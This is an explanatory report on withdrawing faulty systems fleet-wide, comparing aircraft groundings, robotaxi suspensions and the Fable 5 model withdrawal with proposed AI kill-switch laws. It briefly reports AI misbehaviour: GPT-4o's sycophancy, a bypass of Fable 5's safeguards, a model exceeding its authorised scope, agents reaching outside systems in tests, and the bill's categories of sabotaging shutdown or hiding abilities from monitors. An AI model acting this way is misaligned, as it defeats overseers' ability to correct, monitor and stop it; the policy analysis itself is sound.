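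A first stage of a few days would catch a model that often failed outright. It might not catch a fault like GPT-4o's, which took days to become clear even with far more users. Organisations that use a model for work are also unlikely to bring it the same problems that individuals do. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that the company had not made this a primary focus.

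Astra and Argon were major new models, but the GPT-4o fault came in an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle and did not announce in advance. CrowdStrike had staged new versions of its program but not the files it considered routine. A developer that stages only its major launches could similarly send a faulty minor update to all its users at once.

### Does central hosting make up for the reach?

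Hosting a model centrally arguably reduces the damage from a fault. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's instructions and restore the earlier version on its own servers, so users did not have to repair anything. CrowdStrike also withdrew its file centrally, and much sooner than OpenAI withdrew its update, but the damage was on its customers' computers and took days to repair.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same faulty model, and nobody notices the fault for three days. If the developer hosts the model and corrects it in one more day, the companies use a faulty model for a total of 4,000 company-days. If each company runs its own copy and takes thirty more days to install the correction, the total is 33,000. Hosting is therefore clearly better for companies that would all use the same model anyway.

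Now suppose each company uses a different, unrelated program and also takes thirty days to correct a fault in it. A fault in one program causes only 33 company-days of faulty use. If every program eventually has such a fault, the total again reaches 33,000, but the failures are spread over years. Each is small enough for the company's customers to go elsewhere and for technicians to help. Hosting can therefore reduce total harm over time while making the worst single event larger.

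Hosting also speeds up the correction of a fault but not its recognition, which has to come first. If OpenAI had completed its rollback in half the time, users would have had the faulty version for about twelve hours less, but most of them would never have received it if OpenAI had recognised the sycophancy during the small trial.

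## What made it possible to ground a whole fleet?

In late November 2025, regulators ordered immediate work on about 6,000 Airbus A320-family airliners after a single in-flight incident, because the aircraft might all share the same software fault. The incident had caused 22 minor injuries and no deaths. The order worked because aviation already had a way to learn about such faults, find the other aircraft that might have them and ground them.

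### One aircraft loses 100 feet

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose pitched down without a command from the crew. The autopilot corrected the pitch after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, an entry by BEA, France's accident investigators. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

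People outside the airline soon learned of the incident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, heard about it the same day and opened an investigation the next, according to its account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). JetBlue also sent the regulator a service difficulty report, which is quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. In the report, JetBlue identified the faulty part as ELAC 2, one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Thales, which made the computers, examined them in France while NTSB investigators watched.

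JetBlue replaced the computer and put the aircraft back into service, AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported on 5 November. Airbus still had to find out whether other aircraft with the same software were at risk, so it tested possible explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers. It ruled out all of them except a "bit flip", in which a high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a computer's memory, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account by Belgium's solar data centre, SIDC. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

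The affected aircraft had kept flying for the 29 days since the incident. On 11 November, a solar eruption raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years, according to SIDC. If radiation caused the JetBlue incident, that storm put the whole fleet at greater risk before anyone knew it.

### What an airworthiness directive does

A regulator approves an aircraft's design before airlines can use it, and every aircraft built to that design depends on the approval. If the design later proves unsafe, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change the aircraft. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration's order on the A320, applies the legal test that an unsafe condition must be likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design,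 so the agency does not have to prove that each one is faulty. In the A320's case, the worst possible result was an elevator movement strong enough to break the aircraft's structure.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) oversees the A320's design, so it took the lead and issued an emergency directive on 28 November. It notified the FAA under an agreement between the two authorities, and the FAA issued a matching order the same day. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments first, but the law allows them to skip this for "good cause". The FAA sent its order directly to all known US owners and operators of the aircraft, and the order bound each of them on receipt. The FAA formally published the order in January.

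Owners must register their aircraft, so the FAA knew whom to contact. It counted 2,007 aircraft of these models on the US register and estimated that about 550 had the affected configuration. It estimated that each would need three hours' work, at a labour cost of $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for all 550. That figure leaves out parts and the airlines' losses from delayed and cancelled flights.

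The emergency directive required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November, a deadline repeated in its replacement, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). An aircraft already in the air could therefore finish its journey. The one exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

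The directive also allowed an aircraft to carry passengers again once it had the specified earlier version of the computer, and barred its airline from reinstalling the affected version. Each aircraft could therefore return to service as soon as mechanics had finished working on it, without waiting for the others or for the end of the investigation.

A320s that had never received the affected version kept flying throughout, because regulators did not ground the type as a whole (ch-aviation, 2025). If regulators had known only that some A320s were unsafe, they would have had to ground all of them or accept the risk. Accurate records of which version each aircraft carried made the order much cheaper for airlines to obey.

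### Three days to reverse an update

The order covered more than half of the world's A320-family fleet, according to industry sources quoted in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December, three days after the announcement, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed the work.

The repair was quick because it was mostly a rollback. The affected computers ran a recent software version, L104, and airlines restored the previous one, L103+. On newer aircraft this took a few hours at most, and mechanics could do it between flights. ch-aviation reported that some older aircraft needed new hardware.

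Technicians had to reach every aircraft, just as they had to reach every computer after the CrowdStrike crash. But at the FAA's estimate of three hours per aircraft, 6,000 aircraft would need 18,000 hours of work, less than a hundredth of the estimate for the crashed computers. Airlines also already had mechanics who knew the aircraft and were used to working on them between flights.

By rolling back the update, airlines gave up some protection against one danger to avoid another. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, links to a report by the trade publication FlightGlobal that the update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight. Airlines could accept losing this protection because the aircraft had already flown with the earlier version, so its risks were familiar.

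### A cause that remains unproven

Investigators are still trying to establish what happened to flight 1230. The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. In its published account, the board notes that Airbus identified the design of the computer's software as a possible contributing factor.

SIDC doubts that the Sun was responsible, because no solar particle storm was under way on 30 October. It considers a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system, more likely. Either way, a bit flip starts in the hardware, and software determines how much harm it does. Daniels (2026) explains the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Three computers can do the same calculation and outvote one that gives a different answer. A program can also store three copies of important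 data and use two of them to correct the third, as Daniels and his colleagues did for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection, but calls that a guess.

Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus dispute the radiation explanation. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch when control switched from one of these computers to another, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The pitch-down probably occurred during such a switch, according to the BEA's entry. Radiation could still be the cause, because it could have corrupted a computer and so triggered the switch. But if the fault was in the switching and existed before L104, reverting to L103+ would not have removed it.

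The regulators could act without settling this, because they needed only reasonable grounds to believe that one version was dangerous and another version to replace it with. EASA's directive of 8 July 2026 kept the requirement but also accepts other computers that Airbus has approved for the aircraft, so an airline can move to a newer design instead of keeping L103+ indefinitely.

### Fifty aircraft for three months

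In January 2013 regulators used the same power to ground the Boeing 787 because of a hardware fault. A lithium-ion battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston, and nine days later a battery failure forced another to make an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA ordered US airlines to stop flying the 787, and authorities elsewhere did the same. About 50 were in service worldwide.

The Boeing 787s had no earlier battery to return to, so they stayed on the ground for more than three months. Boeing added insulation between the battery's cells and put the whole battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. Investigators still did not know why the batteries had failed when the FAA approved this design in April. The steel box is itself a containment mechanism, designed to work whatever the cause of the fire.

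Regulators do not always act together. The second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, brought the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the type the next day and EASA the day after, but the FAA, the regulator responsible for the design, waited until 13 March.

The length of a grounding matters more when it affects a large part of the fleet. Grounding fifty 787s for 100 days adds up to 5,000 aircraft-days. Grounding all 6,000 A320s for the full three days would have added up to 18,000, and most of them needed much less time. If the repair had taken 100 days, the total would have been 600,000. Airlines could not have replaced half the A320 fleet for that long, and regulators would have been under heavy pressure to let some of the aircraft fly.

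### The suspension of Cruise

The closest equivalent in automated driving is a suspension of permits. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car would have done less harm if it had stayed where it was. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a collision, but it was dangerous here. The software at the chemical reactor in Leveson's example also carried out a standard safety response when doing so was dangerous.

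California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department could act against the whole Californian fleet because every car ran under the company's permits, but it had no power over Cruise's cars in other states. Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless service in those states two days later, then recalled its cars to change how the software responded to a collision.

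The A320 investigators had recordings and parts from the aircraft, which several organisations examined. California's regulators relied more on what the operator told them. A regulator in that position can take longer to recognise a fault, particularly if the company has a reason to play it down.

### When the stop is the hazard

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a system malfunction. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. One car's screen displayed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

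Some passengers reportedly spent nearly two hours in the cars (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. CarExpert (2026) cites a report linking at least three road accidents to the disruption.

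If one robotaxi stalls, a crew can reach it and the police can direct traffic around it. But suppose 100 stall at once and the company has ten crews, each needing fifteen minutes to travel to a car and move it. The last car would wait two and a half hours. A company with enough crews for ordinary breakdowns will usually have far too few for a fault that the whole fleet shares.

San Francisco has had similar stoppages, with fewer reported dangers to passengers. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped there during a power cut in December 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

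A planned suspension can avoid this danger. A regulator can tell a company to stop accepting passengers and let each car finish its trip and park, much as the A320 order let aircraft land. A sudden fault leaves no time for this, so the car needs a backup that can take it to the roadside even when its main system has failed. Cruise's accident shows that the backup must also keep the car still when moving would be dangerous.

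Chinese authorities responded to the Wuhan stoppage by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, published on 29 April. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities, Fortune (2026) reported. But Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide continued their existing services, according to CarExpert. The freeze therefore limited how many cars a future fault could affect without reducing the number already on the road.

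### The conditions for grounding

A grounding starts when somebody notices harm. The JetBlue passengers felt the drop at once, and the aircraft recorded it. If L104 had instead made every flight burn slightly more fuel, airlines might have taken months to link the extra fuel use to the update.

The regulator must then be able to find every aircraft that might have the same fault. It can do this using an aircraft register and maintenance records that show which version each aircraft carries. The FAA could send its order for 550 aircraft only because it knew who owned them.

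Somebody must also have the authority to ground the whole fleet. No single aviation regulator has this power worldwide, since each controls only the aircraft in its own jurisdiction. The effect is almost the same when the regulator responsible for the aircraft's design acts first and the others copy its order, as they did with the A320. In March 2019 the regulator responsible for the 737 MAX's design, the US Federal Aviation Administration, acted late, and others had to decide without it.

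Grounding a fleet requires a safe place for the aircraft to stop and another way for passengers to travel. A parked airliner harms nobody, but the airline loses money and its passengers may miss their journeys. If other aircraft can carry most of them, a regulator can ground the fleet on a suspicion that may prove wrong. When no other aircraft are available, waiting for proof that the repair is safe gets harder each day.

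## Can an AI model be withdrawn the way an aircraft type is grounded?

Airlines needed about three days to change the software on roughly 6,000 Airbus aircraft. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within hours. It could do this because it hosted the models centrally and didn't have to visit any customers. No AI model has come closer to being grounded, although the withdrawal was not a response to an accident.

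### Two models withdrawn in one evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

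The company said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply just before 9:58 p.m. and, a minute later, an error message directing him to an older model, Opus 4.8. He had lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the company received the order. Other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later.

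The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic complained in a statement that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its model was safe.

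| | Airbus A320 family, 2025 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the order | One aircraft pitched down in flight | A report of a way round the safeguards |
| Who did the work | Mechanics, on each aircraft | Anthropic, centrally |
| Time needed | About three days | Under five hours, for the one customer who timed it |
| What users went back to | The previous software version | Older models, such as Opus 4.8 |
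| Terms for return | A named software version, set out in the order | Talks between Anthropic and the government over 18 days |

### A three-day-old model with a substitute

Few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and all of Anthropic's older models stayed available. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that companies might lose service if they had already built Fable 5 into their systems. Some could have done so without deciding to, because their software switches to the newest model automatically. Anthropic called the suspension a "disruption", but neither it nor the law firm described a customer that suffered serious harm.

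The order was also poorly suited to stopping a malfunction. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available). Export controls restrict who may use a product, whereas an airworthiness directive requires owners to make it safe. If a model were giving patients wrong doses, a similar order would require its developer to protect only the patients who were foreign nationals. The order worked as a general withdrawal only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

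### Stopping before release

Developers have also stopped work on models voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks, according to Axios (2026). It paused training of its latest models again in September, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*.

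Holding a model back before release can be expensive for the developer, but no customers rely on it yet, and its exposure is close to zero if the developer keeps it away from outside systems. Withdrawing a model after release is harder because customers may rely on it and its exposure is greater. The company also has more reason to put off the decision.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law requires developers to be able to shut down their models. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change this. That summer, AI agents from several developers reached systems belonging to outside organisations during tests. Lieu argued that these incidents made the bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

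Under the sponsor's draft of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill would cover a company only if it meets thresholds for both computing power and revenue. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* likewise treats both thresholds as necessary, while The Next Web presents either one as enough.

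The revenue test counts only past revenue, so it might not cover new models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not have applied to it in June 2026 if officials counted each model's revenue separately. If they instead combined the revenue from all of a developer's large models, the bill could apply to a new one from its first day. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to update these definitions, so it could specify which method to use.

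A company that met both tests would have to keep the technical ability to do the following:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end access for all users
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the model down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures for use when there is a credible risk of a serious incident. These include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, and moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version.

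The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
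- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The thresholds for death and damage are high by the standards of past software failures. If an AI model had been responsible, Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million would have qualified, but Citigroup's $48 million loss and the Therac-25's six overdoses would not. Officials might still treat a smaller error as a loss of control, which is defined to include a model acting against its operator's instructions in a high-stakes setting. But a model that followed its instructions and gave plausible wrong answers would probably not qualify unless the harm was very large.

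An emergency order also requires an incident to have happened first, whereas aviation regulators can act on a likely danger, as they did with the A320s.

Even the two cases the sponsors cite may fall outside their bill. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the Fable 5 order and an OpenAI incident that July. But the Fable 5 report was about a user bypassing the safeguards, which matches none of the bill's four kinds of incident. The OpenAI incident began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

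### Orders, appeals and fines

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's parameters and operating records, and notify users where possible. Officials would check that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

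Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not defy an order for long. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, and it might accept a fine of about 15% of that if shutting down its main model would cost more.

The bill would do little about failures that are over within hours, because a company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Knight, CrowdStrike and OpenAI each stopped their faulty software sooner than that. In such cases the company itself has to act. A government order would be more useful against a fault that continues for weeks because the developer denies it, as AECL denied the Therac-25's early overdoses, or because the developer cannot afford to stop.

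The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, because otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The sponsors are in a stronger position because House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November and Moran became a co-chair of a new caucus on AI safety, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but the president is a Republican who has dismissed the need for AI guardrails. The scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

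### The Senate's button and Europe's recall power

Under Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, by contrast, anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. According to A News, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study could cause delay.

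Paul's objection blocked the shortcut but did not defeat the bill. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring still counted mandatory kill switches among the ideas awaiting the next Congress.

The European Union already has such a power. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission does not have to wait for a set number of deaths or amount of damage. It may first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion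 in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of the largest daily fine under the American bill. The power covers only the EU market, so a provider could comply and keep the model running elsewhere.

### Switching to another model

When one model is withdrawn, users can move to another. The error message Willison received on losing access to Fable 5 named a replacement. This makes a withdrawal safer for people who depend on AI, much as other aircraft can carry the passengers of a grounded type. But it also means a faulty agent may keep running on another model.

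An agent's "harness" is the program that gives its model instructions, memory and tools. In an interview with USA Today, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the harness to a stage and the model to an actor. If one model becomes unavailable, the harness can send its requests to another company's model. A harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can run on several computers at once. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked.

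Nguyen's conclusion is too pessimistic for ordinary malfunctions. If a shop's agent issues wrong refunds because of a fault in its model's parameters, switching to an unrelated model may well fix the problem. If the fault is in the harness, such as an instruction to refund every late order twice, a new model may repeat the mistake. But the shop can find its own harness and switch it off, or cancel the agent's access to the payment system. Nguyen's argument is much stronger for an agent that nobody can find or that its owner refuses to stop.

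Companies can stop their own AI agents only if they have prepared to. A Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, cited by ITPro, found that 79% worked in organisations without a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells security and compliance products, so it benefits from alarming results. Even if the true figure is much lower, many companies would have to rely on the model's developer to stop their agents.

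Capacity on replacement models may also run short if many customers need it at once. Suppose three developers each handle a third of all requests, and each can take on 20% more than usual. If one withdraws its models, the other two can absorb only 40% of its traffic. Anthropic's customers had an easier time in June because the company's older models were already running and few customers had fully moved to the new one.

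Switching also takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check that a substitute met their own policies, their promises to customers and industry rules before sending it work. A hospital that has tested one model on its patients' records cannot assume that another will make the same number of mistakes. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models, because larger ones can afford a range of them.

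### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, because downloaded copies run without contacting the developer. Phillips reports that on 1 December 2026 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters that users can run on their own hardware or through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon could stop offering Ergo through its cloud, but copies on other people's computers would keep working.

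Lieu said in August that his bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he did not rule out including them in an alert system later. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can download a model and change it however they want. A developer that finds a fault can publish a correction and a warning, but it may not know who has the model, whereas aviation regulators can write to the owner of every aircraft.

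Partial withdrawal may still be worthwhile. Many organisations lack the hardware to run a very large model, so they rent access to one from a cloud company. Suppose 80% of the use of a faulty open-weight model passes through three cloud companies. If all three stop offering it, they cut exposure by 80%, even though downloaded copies still work. This helps with an accidental fault, because most people who learn that their model is unsafe will want to replace it, but it helps much less against someone who wants to keep using the model because it is unsafe.

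One advantage of open-weight models is that a faulty update reaches only those who choose to install it, because the developer cannot change the copies people already have. Users of hosted models may receive a faulty update without doing anything, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025.

### Harm from a sudden stop

A sudden withdrawal can interrupt work halfway through. Suppose an agent has paid 600 of 1,000 employees when its model is withdrawn. If the company restarts the job with another model and has no reliable record of the payments, it may pay those 600 people twice. The developer could reduce this risk by refusing new tasks but letting existing ones finish, as the A320 order let aircraft complete their journeys. That is reasonable when the fault causes occasional errors, but not when the agent is making the wrong payments.

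Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt a company's work overnight, and could cause economic harm if officials used the power too readily or without clear standards. H.R. 9917 only partly addresses this risk. The department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and any order would have to be proportionate. But the company receiving the order would have to notify users only afterward, with no minimum period before the shutdown, so a hospital could get the notice minutes before its software stopped.

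Users of Fable 5 had slightly more time. Willison had read Anthropic's statement by 9:01 p.m., while he still had access, so he had at least 58 minutes' warning. But it was Friday evening, and many people who might have needed to change a company's software had gone home. A regulator could require longer notice when the danger is not immediate, and could require companies to name a substitute before using a model for essential work.

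### Who should decide?

Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown, while Kennedy wants to leave the decision to companies. In an October 2026 article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

Companies can act faster than governments and usually know more. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that anyone using a kill switch will want to act quickly and be confident that it is necessary, and that both are harder for a government official than for the model's operator. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, says the government is very unlikely to be able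 to use such a law immediately to solve a problem like a cyber intrusion.

But companies also have strong reasons to wait. Switching off a data centre stops every customer's work there, and those customers may sue or leave. Vermeer argued that a company may never find it rational to use its switch if it faces no liability for failing to use it. This is most likely when the harm falls on outsiders, because the developer may then lose more by stopping than by continuing. Liability for the harm would give the developer a reason to stop sooner, regardless of who else could order a shutdown.

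The Fable 5 order partly supports both sides. The government acted within three days of the release, faster than most critics expect of it. But it also stopped every customer's access over a fault that Anthropic considered minor, without giving the company its evidence in writing. An aviation regulator can draw on independent accident investigators, and it publishes the reasons for its orders. H.R. 9917 would let officials demand documents and conduct investigations, which could improve the evidence. It would also require a report to Congress after each order. Anthropic has since called for strong regulation and a transparent process for government involvement in releases.

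Even a government order depends on the company's cooperation, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes, because the company's own staff would have to carry it out. Regulators similarly rely on airlines to keep grounded aircraft out of the air, and airlines generally comply because flying without permission would be easy to detect and would put their business at risk. Officials could check whether a suspended hosted model still answered requests, but they could not easily see whether its developer was still using it internally.

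### The case for a minimum

Supporters of a kill-switch law can accept most of these objections and still argue that developers should have to be able to shut down their own systems, even if they cannot stop anyone else's. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in the press release from Lieu's office that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system, and that Congress should act before a crisis. Guccione told ITPro that a kill switch would not address every risk but would set an emergency baseline.

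Thierer, however, fears that a government requirement would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the requirement and stop competing to do better. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports kill switches that people control. The two do not necessarily disagree, since monitoring can trigger a switch. Derek Bambauer, another law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a shutdown could remove AI systems that defend against cyberattacks, and that the law could make foreign competitors more attractive.

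The supporters' argument is strongest for large hosted models, where one company can cut off almost all use. Anthropic has shown that it can do this, but that does not show that every other developer can. A legal minimum would matter most for a company that had never tried. H.R. 9917 would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down a model but not to practise doing so, and an untested ability could prove as useless as Knight Capital's position limit.

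A developer could test the switch safely by announcing that one model would be unavailable for an hour on a quiet Sunday, then sending requests through every cloud service that offers it, as Willison did through one. Any request that still received an answer would reveal a route that the switch did not close. Customers could use the same hour to check whether their systems moved safely to a substitute.

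## When can people carry on by hand?

If a company loses access to its AI model and has no substitute, people must do the work themselves or leave it undone. How long they can keep going depends on how fast they work and how much work was finished in advance. Both are known for the failure of Britain's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023, because an independent panel and NATS, the air traffic company involved, each published a detailed investigation.

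### One flight plan stops two computers

Airlines file a plan for each flight. A NATS program picks out the part of the route that crosses UK airspace and passes it on for controllers to use. At 8:32 a.m. on a public holiday, the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the program searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The airline's plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

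The program treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself so that no false data could reach controllers. Its backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both stopped within about 20 seconds.

The panel thought the program should have set the one plan aside and carried on. NATS replied that the software could not distinguish a problem with one plan from a problem with many, so stopping was safest. Stopping was safe only because controllers also had a store of plans for the next four hours and staff who could type plans in. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure that day. But staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour, while the program handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak.

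### How long a store lasts

The backlog grows each hour by the normal rate minus the manual rate. At 800 plans an hour normally and 60 by hand, it grows by 740 an hour. A store delays the moment when the backlog starts to matter:

hours until the store runs out = hours of work stored × normal rate ÷ (normal rate − manual rate)

For NATS this gives 4 × 800 ÷ 740, or 4.3 hours, so typing plans by hand added only about twenty minutes. The Denbighshire Free Press reports a lower normal rate, an average of around 400 plans an hour, at which the store would still have lasted only 4.7 hours. The manual rate has a large effect only when it is close to the normal rate.

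| Manual rate as a share of the normal rate | How long a four-hour store lasts |
|---|---|
| 7.5% (60 plans out of 800) | 4.3 hours |
| One third | 6 hours |
| One half | 8 hours |
| 80% | 20 hours |

Automatic processing was out for 5 hours and 55 minutes. By this arithmetic, staff working at a third of the normal rate would only just have covered the gap.

In practice NATS had to restrict flights much earlier, because stored plans go out of date. Aircraft change speed, height and route, and airlines move departure times. Staff spent most of their effort correcting the plans of aircraft already in the air. NATS believes these corrections become too numerous to enter by hand after about two hours, however many plans are stored. It also had to restrict flights in advance, because a limit on departures does not affect aircraft that have already taken off.

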